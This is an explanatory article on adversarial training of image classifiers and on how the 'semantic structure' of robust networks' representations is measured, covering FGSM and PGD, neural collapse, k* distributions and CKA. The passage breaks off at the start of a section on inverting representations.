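# Semantic structure of internal representations in adversarially trained networks

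## What are adversarial training and semantic structure?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. Anyone with access to an ordinary image-recognition network can usually make it mislabel a photograph by changing the photograph too slightly for people to see. The method trains the network on such altered photographs, not just on clean ones. Researchers developed it for security, but it also seems to make networks arrange images internally more as people would sort them. This arrangement is loosely called "semantic structure", but the term covers at least three different properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and concern image classifiers.

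### Classifiers and their representations

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and it helps to cut the network in two just before the last layer. Everything up to the cut turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $R(x)$, the activations of the penultimate layer. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, follow the usual convention and call this list the representation of $x$. The last layer is a linear readout. For each class $c$ it has a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and it computes a score

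$$s_c = w_c \cdot R(x) + b_c .$$

The class with the highest score becomes the label.

If the representation has $k$ numbers, each picture is a point in $k$-dimensional space, and the distance between two pictures is the straight-line distance $\|R(x_1) - R(x_2)\|_2$. The readout divides this space with flat boundaries and chooses a label based only on the region a point falls in, so two networks can give every picture the same label and still arrange the points quite differently.

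### The datasets

Papers on this subject often use four collections of labelled images. The easiest is MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). Each image is greyscale and measures 28 by 28 pixels (Idiap, *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*).

CIFAR-10 is the main dataset in this research. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 for each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each pixel has three colour values, so each picture is a list of 3,072 numbers. The dataset has no official broad categories, but *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (Bai, Yan and colleagues, 2021) splits the classes into six animals and four non-animals.

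CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of 600 pictures each, and the dataset itself groups them into 20 broad superclasses of five classes. Some of the groupings are rough. Bus and pickup truck belong to "vehicles 1", while streetcar belongs to "vehicles 2" along with lawn-mower and rocket. Krizhevsky concedes that mushrooms "aren't really fruit or vegetables". A network may therefore fail to reproduce the 20 superclasses without missing anything about meaning.

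ImageNet is much larger. The version in common use comes from a yearly competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. This version has 1,000 classes from WordNet, a database that orders nouns from the general to the specific, and the 2012 edition contains 1,431,167 annotated images. The organisers chose classes so that none is a subcategory of another, but WordNet still places them in a tree of broader categories, which gives researchers an independent record of which classes are related.

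### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered each pixel value in a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, which changed the label that the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet gave it.

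To study such attacks one has to fix how much the attacker may change. Write the altered image as $x + \delta$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the size of $\delta$, and there are two common ways to measure that size:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm on the left is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm on the right is the length of the whole change, so if it is capped, a large change to one value means the others can change less.

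The standard ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that values range from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets the attacker change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8 levels in either direction. A value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, but a value of 3 can fall only to 0 because the altered image must still be valid. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the clipping step that enforces this. Papers write the same budget as 8, 0.031 or 8/255, depending on the scale.

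With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, also common on CIFAR-10, the attacker could change one colour value by 127 levels or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that small changes to pixel values can matter because their effects add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values and the weights have average magnitude $m$. An attacker who shifts each value by $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 picture with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or 8 brightness levels out of 255, the increase is about $96m$, as much as switching 96 values of average weight from black to full brightness. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that over short distances these networks behave enough like them for the argument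 to apply.

The budget must also be small enough that the right answer stays the same. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label reliably.

### How an attacker finds the alteration

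The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that is large when a network with weights $\theta$ gives a poor answer for image $x$ with true label $y$. Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

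$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and shifts the corresponding pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Carlini and Wagner note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the method is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest alteration that works.

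Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted image. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping the change to each pixel at $\pm\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of 2 levels within a budget of 8, starting from a random point inside it. Seven such steps could cover 14 levels, so without projection the image could end up outside the budget.

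Repeating the gradient step makes an attack stronger. Their robust CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses were nearly the same each time. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. This is still unproven, and current evaluations tend to use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

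### Adversarial training

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small on clean images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst images an attacker could produce:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice the procedure is a loop:

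1. Take a batch of clean images with their labels.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network as it currently stands.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, with the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, and go back to step 1 with new images.

Because the weights keep changing, adversarial examples from earlier in training are of little use, and step 2 has to generate new ones for every batch. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that this typically makes the method more than ten times slower than standard training.

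Step 4 might not lower the worst-case loss, since the attacker can respond to the new weights. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neural networks meet neither condition, so Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

The robustness gained from adversarial training depends heavily on the attack used to generate the training images. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images from MNIST and cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise that moved each pixel by the same amount left the error at 86.2%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained against FGSM with large perturbations, the networks fitted the narrow set of images that a one-step attack produces and had no resistance to PGD.

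TRADES, a widely used variant by Zhang and colleagues, adds a loss for wrong labels on clean images to a penalty for the largest change in the network's output that an attacker can cause within the budget. The penalty's weight sets the balance between accuracy on clean images and stability.

### The cost in clean accuracy

A network trained this way (a robust network) usually does worse on clean images than a standard network, which is trained only on clean images. Zhang and colleagues measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network. When they raised the TRADES weight from 0.1 to 5, accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

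*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the accuracy of each of 186 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with the published accuracy of a standard network of the same or a similar design.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean gap to matched standard network | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
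| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

About half of the matches use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The averages include many old models, and the newest model on the leaderboard is from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the set reaches 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.3% under attack, so the loss of clean accuracy in the best models is probably smaller than the first row suggests.

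The accuracy gap between robust and standard networks of the same design makes their representations harder to compare, because differences in how they arrange images can partly reflect the difference in accuracy.

### Three meanings of "semantic structure"

Adversarial training only minimizes loss on altered images. Its objective contains no term for animals, vehicles or distances between representations, so experiments are needed to determine whether semantic structure also appears. The answer may differ for each of the three properties called semantic structure. Four classes are enough to distinguish these properties: cat, dog, car and truck.

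One property is that similar representations imply similar content. If two images have nearly the same $R(x)$, a person should see roughly the same thing in both. Engstrom and colleagues hold that a good representation should have this property, and they found that standard networks lack it. They adjusted one image's pixels until its representation nearly matched that of a second, unrelated image, but the result still looked like the first image. A standard network can therefore give, for example, a clear picture of a truck almost the same representation as a picture of a cat.

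This property requires images with similar representations to look similar, but it does not require two pictures of cats to have similar representations. A "network" that simply copies the pixel values has the property, because two images with nearly the same pixel values are nearly the same picture. But in that representation a white cat on snow lies far from a black cat on a sofa, the cats form no cluster, and there is no reason for them to lie near the dogs, and the network would also be a poor classifier.

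Another property is that related classes lie close together. Closeness is usually measured between class means, where a class mean is the average representation of all images with one label. The cat mean should be nearer to the dog mean than to the car or truck mean. Bai and colleagues claim this for robust networks and call it a hierarchical clustering effect. The property can hold even when the classes overlap. Suppose the representation is a single number, with cats spread from 0 to 4, dogs from 2 to 6, cars from 20 to 24 and trucks from 22 to 26. The cat mean is 2 away from the dog mean and 20 away from the car mean, but many cats have a dog as their nearest neighbour.

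The last property is that each class forms one tight cluster. All cat representations lie close to the cat mean, with clear space around the cluster. At its extreme, this property prevents related classes from being closer together than unrelated ones. In the idealised end state known as neural collapse, every class shrinks to its mean and the means become equally far apart. Four classes then sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so cat is as far from dog as from truck.

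A network can also have related classes close together and tight clusters and still fail on content. For example, it might represent every clean photograph of a cat within 0.1 of the number 0, dogs within 0.1 of 1, cars within 0.1 of 10 and trucks within 0.1 of 11. Every measurement on clean photographs would look excellent, but an attacker might still be able to move a truck's representation from 11 to 0 by changing the photograph invisibly. No average over a test set would reveal this, because the claim about content also covers images that are in no dataset until someone makes them.

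## How is the structure of a representation measured?

To measure structure, a researcher nearly always starts by running a set of labelled images through a network and recording the representations. The measures differ in what the researcher then averages or compares, and that choice determines which of the three meanings of semantic structure the result relates to. No average over a test set can establish the claim about content, so most of the measures below concern the other two meanings, and a few concern none of the three.

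To compare them, suppose a representation has only two numbers and the class means are cat (3, 1), dog (3, −1), car (−3, 1) and truck (−3, −1). The first number separates animals from vehicles, and the second separates the two classes within each group. In this paired layout, every mean lies √10, or about 3.16, from the centre. An equidistant layout instead needs three numbers. Its means point in the directions (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), and also lie 3.16 from the centre.

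### Distances and angles between classes

To test whether related classes lie close together, Bai and colleagues compute the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and then a matrix of normalised distances:

$$F(a,b) = \frac{\|\mu_a - \mu_b\|_2}{\max_c \|\mu_a - \mu_c\|_2}$$

Each row of the matrix belongs to one class, and dividing by the largest distance in the row makes its highest entry 1. They also use a matrix of cosines between class weight vectors:

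$$C(a,b) = \frac{W_a \cdot W_b}{\|W_a\|_2 \, \|W_b\|_2}$$

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way and −1 that they point in opposite directions. If each weight vector points in the same direction as its class mean, the two layouts give these values:

| Layout and measure | Cat–dog | Cat–car | Cat–truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, distance | 2 | 6 | 6.32 |
| Paired, normalised distance | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1 |
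| Paired, cosine | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Equidistant, distance | 5.16 | 5.16 | 5.16 |
| Equidistant, normalised distance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equidistant, cosine | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

The equidistant layout separates the classes perfectly, and its closest pair is more than twice as far apart as the closest pair in the paired layout. But it loses the hierarchy, since nothing in the lower three rows indicates that a cat has more in common with a dog than with a truck.

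The distance matrix compares only class means, so it does not show whether classes overlap. One remote class can also distort it. If the frog mean lay very far from the rest, every other class would have a large maximum in its row, so all the remaining distances would look small. Papers also tend to show the matrix as a heatmap, so readers have to judge by eye whether the blocks are there. A single number would be easier to check, such as the average distance within a superclass divided by the average distance between superclasses. That ratio is 0.32 in the paired layout and 1 in the equidistant one.

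The cosine matrix needs more careful interpretation, because the vectors $W_a$ are not the readout weights $w_a$. Bai and colleagues take a trained network, remove its activation functions and batch normalisation, and replace maximum pooling with average pooling. This leaves a linear network with the original weights. The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels is then the same for every image, and $W_a$ is this gradient. The cosine matrix therefore describes a modified network that nobody would use as a classifier. Bai and colleagues expect its class directions to carry over to the intact network, but they offer this as an intuition. The distance matrix comes from the intact network, so it seems to be stronger evidence.

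Cosines also depend on where the origin is. Adding 10 to both coordinates of every mean in the paired layout changes none of the distances, but the cat–dog cosine becomes 0.995 and the cat–car cosine 0.955, so the hierarchy almost disappears from the cosines. Subtracting the global mean $\mu_G$ (the average over all classes) first fixes this for class means. Similarly, adding the same vector to every weight vector $w_c$ changes the cosines but not the predicted labels, because it changes all the scores for an image by the same amount. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the sum of the weight vectors towards zero, so this effect is probably small in practice.

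After centring, the average cosine cannot be used to test for hierarchy. If all the centred means have the same length, the cosines in each row, including the 1 for a class with itself, add up to zero. The other three cosines therefore average −1/3 in both layouts. Only their spread differs, with a standard deviation of 0.81 in the paired layout and 0 in the equidistant one.

### Separation and tightness

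Measures of the third property, that each class forms one tight cluster, have to use individual images. The simplest is the accuracy of a nearest-class-mean classifier, which ignores the network's readout and gives each image the label of the closest class mean:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\min_c \|R(x_i) - \mu_c\|_2 = y_i\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the closest mean belongs to the true label $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compute the means from clean training images, then use them to score other sets of images, including attacked ones. They repeat this for inner layers, replacing $R(x)$ with each layer's activations, which shows how far into the network the classes separate. They also report a matching rate, the share of images for which the nearest-mean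 rule and the network give the same label, whether or not that label is correct.

High accuracy means that most images lie closer to their own class mean than to any other, but the classes need not form tight clusters. Accuracy also counts all errors equally. In the one-number example from the previous section, where cats ran from 0 to 4 and dogs from 2 to 6, a quarter of the cats would lie nearer the dog mean if they were evenly spread. The same holds for the dogs, cars and trucks, so accuracy would be 75%, even though every wrong label would be in the right superclass.

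Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) applied a stricter test in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They tracked four quantities as training continued after the networks labelled nearly all training images correctly. In the formulas below, $h$ is the representation of an image, $C$ is the number of classes, and $\tilde\mu_c$ is the centred class mean $\mu_c - \mu_G$ rescaled to length 1.

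1. NC1, variability collapse. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$, the average of $(h-\mu_c)(h-\mu_c)^\top$ over all images, goes to zero.
2. NC2, equal lengths and angles. The lengths $\|\mu_c - \mu_G\|_2$ become equal, and for every pair of different classes $\tilde\mu_a \cdot \tilde\mu_b \to -\frac{1}{C-1}$.
3. NC3, alignment of the readout. Each readout vector turns to point at its class mean: $w_c/\|w_c\|_2 - \tilde\mu_c \to 0$. This is the form that Su and colleagues use.
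4. NC4, nearest-mean decisions. The network's label becomes the label of the closest class mean: $\arg\max_c (w_c \cdot h + b_c) \to \arg\min_c \|h - \mu_c\|_2$.

With four classes, $-\frac{1}{C-1}$ is −1/3, so full neural collapse gives the equidistant layout. Papyan and colleagues point out that the network is then no more likely to confuse one pair of classes than another.

Most of the four neural collapse properties are compatible with a hierarchy, so it matters which of them a paper has measured. Suppose the classes in the paired layout are very tight and the readout vectors equal the class means. Then NC1 holds, the means have equal lengths, the readout aligns with them, and the network always assigns the label of the nearest mean, but the angles between the means are not all equal. Showing that a network satisfies NC1 and NC4 therefore does not show whether its related classes lie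 close together.

The size of $\Sigma_W$ also means little on its own, because dividing every representation by 10 divides $\Sigma_W$ by 100 but leaves the classes equally easy to separate. It has to be compared with the spread between classes, $\Sigma_B$, which is the average of $(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$. Comparing only the total variances can hide overlap between individual classes. In the paired layout, the between-class variance is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Suppose the images of each class scatter around their mean with a variance of 1 in each direction. Cats and dogs are then only two standard deviations apart, even though the between-class total is 10 and the within-class total is only 2. If the scatter is normally distributed, about 16% of the cats would be closer to the dogs' mean than to their own.

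Papyan and colleagues took these measurements on training images. A class can form a tight cluster there and a looser one on test images.

For attacked images there is the further question of whose class means to use. Su and colleagues take the means of the attacked images for the four collapse measures and the means of the clean training images for nearest-class-mean accuracy, and the two choices can give opposite impressions. Suppose an attack moves every cat exactly onto the dog mean, every dog onto the car mean, every car onto the truck mean and every truck onto the cat mean. Around their own new means the attacked images still form four perfect clusters, so NC1 and NC2 come out exactly as before the attack. Accuracy against the clean means is zero. Su and colleagues add a measure that catches this, the average angle between each class's clean mean and its attacked mean $\tilde\mu'_c$:

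$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \arccos\big(\tilde\mu_c \cdot \tilde\mu'_c\big)$$

This measure is called simplex similarity, although it is a distance, and 0 means no change. In the paired layout, the attack just described would give about 108 degrees.

### Neighbours

The measures so far treat a class as something with one centre. A class could instead consist of several separate groups, such as cats on sofas and cats on snow, with other classes in between. The $k^*$ distribution, from Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, aims to detect this. For each image one sorts all the others by distance and finds the rank of the first one with a different label:

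$$k^*(x) = \min\{\, i : \text{the } i\text{-th nearest neighbour of } x \text{ has another label} \,\}$$

Dividing by the number of images in the class gives a value of at most about 1. If a class of 50 images forms one isolated cluster, each image's 49 nearest neighbours belong to its class and the 50th does not, so the value is 50/50 = 1. If the same class splits into ten isolated groups of five, the value is 5/50 = 0.1.

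Kotyan and colleagues then take the skewness of these values within a class, which measures how lopsided they are around their average $\bar k$:

$$\gamma = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum (k^* - \bar k)^3}{\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum (k^* - \bar k)^2\big)^{3/2}}$$

If most images are deep inside one cluster and a few are at its edge, most values are high with a tail of low ones, and $\gamma$ is negative. Kotyan and colleagues call a class clustered when $\gamma$ is below −0.5, fractured when it is above 0.5, and overlapped in between. In a fractured class most values are low, and in an overlapped class they are spread fairly evenly. Kotyan and colleagues chose the cut-offs by looking at examples.

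Kotyan and colleagues applied this measure to a standard ResNet-50, using 80 photographs for each of 16 everyday categories. At the penultimate layer, the elephants counted as clustered, with an average of 0.62 and a skewness of −1.06, while the bicycles counted as fractured, with 0.15 and 2.59. The network still labelled 98.75% of the elephants and 97.5% of the bicycles correctly. The researchers stress that the measure cannot replace accuracy, because a readout can label a class well even when the class is in several pieces.

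Skewness is best read alongside the average, because it depends on the shape of the distribution and not on its level. It is also undefined in the ideal case where every image has the same $k^*$, because the denominator is then zero. A bigger problem for measuring semantic structure is that $k^*$ does not depend on which class the first stranger belongs to. A terrier gets a value of 1 before scaling whether its nearest neighbour is another breed of terrier or a fire engine. On a dataset with many similar classes, a network with excellent semantic organisation could therefore have very low $k^*$ values. Ranks also contain no distances, as Kotyan and colleagues acknowledge, so a narrow gap between two classes and a wide one can give the same result.

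### Movement under attack

Some measures follow each image from its clean version $x_i$ to its attacked version $x'_i$. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, use three of them on 48 small MNIST networks. The first is displacement, the average distance an attack moves a representation relative to the median distance between two clean images:

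$$d = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|R(x_i) - R(x'_i)\|_2}{\operatorname{median}_{i,j} \|R(x_i) - R(x_j)\|_2}$$

The division makes networks of different scales comparable, but the formula does not account for direction. In the paired layout, the nearest-mean rule relabels a cat that moves 1.1 units towards the dogs but not one that moves 2.9 units towards the cars.

Neighbour recovery is the share of attacked images whose own clean version is still among the $k$ clean images closest to them. Ismalej and colleagues set $k$ to 10 and use 1,000 clean images. The score can be misleadingly low when classes are tightly clustered. If a hundred cat images have nearly identical representations, a tiny shift can push the clean version out of the nearest ten even though the attacked image is still in the cluster.

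Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the clean and the attacked representations as two clouds of points:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(h_i,h_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(h'_i,h'_j) - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(h_i,h'_j)$$

Here $h_i = R(x_i)$, $h'_i = R(x'_i)$, and $k(u,v) = \exp(-\|u-v\|^2/m^2)$, with $m$ the median distance between points. The kernel $k$ is near 1 for close points and near 0 for distant ones, so MMD is zero if the clouds coincide and grows as they separate. To judge significance, Ismalej and colleagues shuffle points between the clean and attacked sets 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the real ones. But MMD does not depend on which point belongs to which image. If an attack swapped the representations of the cat and dog images, the two clouds would be the same and MMD would be zero.

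Accuracy can fall with little change in any of these measures, because images near a decision boundary do not have to move far to cross it. In one of their results, a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255 lowered the accuracy of a standard network from 89.3% to 80.6%. In the raw penultimate layer, the displacement was only 0.07, every clean image was still among the ten nearest neighbours of its attacked version, and the MMD test found no significant difference (p = 0.92).

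Of the three meanings, displacement is closest to the claim about content, but it tests something like the converse, namely whether nearly identical images have similar representations. The two overlap, because if no attack within the budget can move a truck's representation near those of cats, one kind of counterexample to the claim is impossible, at least for trucks in the test set. Displacement doesn't rule out counterexamples that start from noise or from an image outside the test set, and the average can be low even when the representations of a few images move far.

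### Why scatter plots are weak evidence

Many papers support claims about clusters with a two-dimensional plot, usually made with t-SNE or UMAP. Both methods show each image as a dot and are designed to keep images that are neighbours in the full representation close together. They lose a lot of other information, including most of the distances between groups, and the plot can change with the settings.

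Kotyan and colleagues used four methods to plot the final-layer scores of one ResNet-50 on the same images. The t-SNE and UMAP plots had clearly separated clusters, while the classes overlapped in the PCA and Isomap plots. Someone who saw only one plot would form a firm opinion about how separate the classes are, but that opinion would depend on the plotting method.

Two-dimensional plots are also unreliable for judging class hierarchy, because they can't show more than three classes as equally far apart. The most even arrangement of four points on a plane is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides, so each of four equidistant classes would falsely appear closer to two of the others than to the third. The ten equidistant classes of a fully collapsed CIFAR-10 network need nine dimensions. A two-dimensional plot has to place some of them closer together than others, and if cat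 happens to land beside dog, their closeness looks like semantic structure.

t-SNE plots of representations usually contain only clean images, which can form tidy clusters even in a network that is easy to attack. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2023) presents t-SNE plots of networks trained on CIFAR-10 without attacks and suggests that the clearer class boundaries in some of them indicate more resistance to attack, which doesn't follow from the plots.

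The same caution applies to measurements computed from a low-dimensional visualization. Ismalej and colleagues base their main results on three-dimensional coordinates from a related method, M-PHATE, but they also report values for the raw 64-dimensional representation, which are safer to use.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of representations of the same images. The sets can come from two layers of one network, from two networks, or from one layer before and after an attack. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables with one row per image and one column per activation, with each column shifted to average zero. Linear CKA is

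$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F} = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The form on the right is easier to interpret. $XX^\top$ lists how similar each image is to every other image in the first set, $YY^\top$ does the same for the second, and CKA is the cosine between the two lists. It is 1 if they are proportional. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a representation has no effect, and the two layers can have different numbers of activations.

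With one image per class, the paired and equidistant layouts have a CKA of 0.64. If the paired layout is scrambled so that cat sits beside car and dog beside truck, its CKA with the original paired layout is 0.22. Two layers that both arranged the images in this scrambled way would still have a CKA of 1, because CKA measures agreement between two arrangements and can't show whether either one groups the images sensibly. It could test for meaning if one of the two lists came from people's judgements of which images are alike, but it tests none of the three claims when both lists come from networks.

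### What CKA has found in robust networks

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, used CKA to compare standard and robust networks layer by layer. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and ResNet-50s with a budget of 4/255 on ImageNette and ImageWoof, two ten-class subsets of ImageNet. ImageNette's classes are easy to tell apart, while ImageWoof's are ten kinds of dog. Training used 10 steps of PGD and testing used 20. The main standard CIFAR-10 network had 94.9% accuracy on clean test images and 0% under attack, while the robust one had 87.6% and 44.2%.

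Cianfarani and colleagues then computed the CKA between every pair of layers on clean images. In standard networks, the heatmap of these values has bright squares along the diagonal, known as block structure. Layers within a square resemble each other and differ from the rest. In robust networks, the blocks almost disappear, and layers far apart resemble each other much more. The effect grew as the perturbation budget used in training increased from 2/255 to 16/255. It appeared on all three datasets, and two other similarity measures showed the same trend on the smaller ResNet-18. Layers of a robust network had little in common with those of a standard network of the same design.

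Research on standard networks suggests that robust networks may lose block structure only because fewer images produce unusually large activations, not because their representations are organised more meaningfully. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) found that layers inside a block share one dominant direction of variation, and that removing this direction nearly eliminates the block. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traces the direction to a small number of images with far larger values along it than the rest. CKA is sensitive to such images. If one image's activations are 100 times larger than usual, its similarity with itself is 10,000 times larger, and a few such values can determine the whole score.

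Some of Cianfarani and colleagues' results also count against a semantic reading. The blocks in standard networks became clearer on adversarial examples, which those networks misclassify, so block structure does not track whether a network classifies its input correctly. The blocks also faded on ImageWoof, whose classes do not divide into animals and vehicles. A test using the class labels gave mixed results. CKA sums contributions from pairs of images, so one can calculate the share of the score that comes from pairs with the same label. Cianfarani and colleagues expected this share to be lower in robust networks, which would fit those networks' lower clean accuracy. It was lower on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette but much higher on ImageWoof.

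In their interpretation, robust training is a harder task that uses more of a network's capacity, so its layers specialise less. Narrower networks do show more similarity between distant layers. But capacity probably doesn't fully explain this, because making the robust networks about ten times larger did little to bring the blocks back.

A separate experiment used CKA to compare each layer's representations of clean images with those of the same images under attack. In standard networks, the attack left up to the first third of the layers largely unaffected, but CKA then fell to nearly zero by the end of the network. In robust networks, CKA stayed high until roughly the last ten layers.

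Ghofrani and colleagues extended this to networks trained with contrastive learning. In this method, a network is trained without labels to give similar representations to two randomly cropped or recoloured versions of the same photograph, and dissimilar representations to different photographs. A supervised version treats all photographs of one class as matches. The researchers trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with both methods and with ordinary supervised learning, each with and without adversarial training (5 steps of PGD, budget 8/255).

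Without adversarial training, clean and attacked representations were very different under all three methods, particularly near the end of the network. An attack with a budget of 4/255 also reduced these networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 84.3% to 19.6% for the label-free version and from 93.6% to 30.3% for the supervised contrastive version. After adversarial training, clean and attacked representations were similar under all three methods, and larger training budgets increased the similarity. Ghofrani and colleagues interpret the dissimilarity in standard networks as a sign that those networks fail to extract an image's content, which stays the same when an attack changes only the image's style.

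The robust contrastive networks, however, were trained almost directly to produce this similarity. Their loss includes a term that treats an image and its attacked version as a matching pair, which rewards similar representations for the two. Supervised adversarial training encourages the similarity less directly. The network has to give the attacked image its original label, and the easiest way to do that may be to keep its representation close to that of the original image. In both cases, the result only compares an image with a barely altered copy. It doesn't show whether the image's other neighbours are related to it, so a network with the scrambled layout could pass the test perfectly.

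CKA can be high even when an attack moves every image. Suppose, in the paired layout again, that an attack swaps every cat with a dog and every car with a truck. The network now misclassifies every image, but the CKA between clean and attacked representations is 1, because the new arrangement is a mirror image of the old one and each image is as similar to every other as before. Low CKA does show that an attack has rearranged the images, so the results for standard networks are informative about damage. The high scores of robust networks are harder to interpret without accuracy or displacement measurements.

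Ghofrani and colleagues also compared networks across the three training methods. Beyond the first few layers, standard networks had little in common, while robust ones resembled each other noticeably more. They describe this similarity as convergence towards a universal set of representations. It may well be a real regularity, but networks can converge for many reasons. For example, two networks that both sorted their images by background colour would also have a CKA close to 1.

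## Do images with similar robust representations have similar content?

Test-set averages cannot settle this question, so researchers search for counterexamples, which are pairs of images that have nearly the same representation but look different to people. Engstrom and colleagues ran this search on standard and robust networks in 2019, and later work has mostly tested their conclusion more strictly.

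Many images are bound to share a representation. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and ResNet-50, the network in most of these experiments, reduces them to a representation of 2,048 numbers. Any photograph therefore has at least 148,480 independent directions in which tiny changes don't affect the representation. The question is whether those changes would matter to a person.

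### Inverting a representation

Engstrom and colleagues take a source image $x_1$ and an unrelated target image $x_2$, and alter the source until its representation matches the target's:

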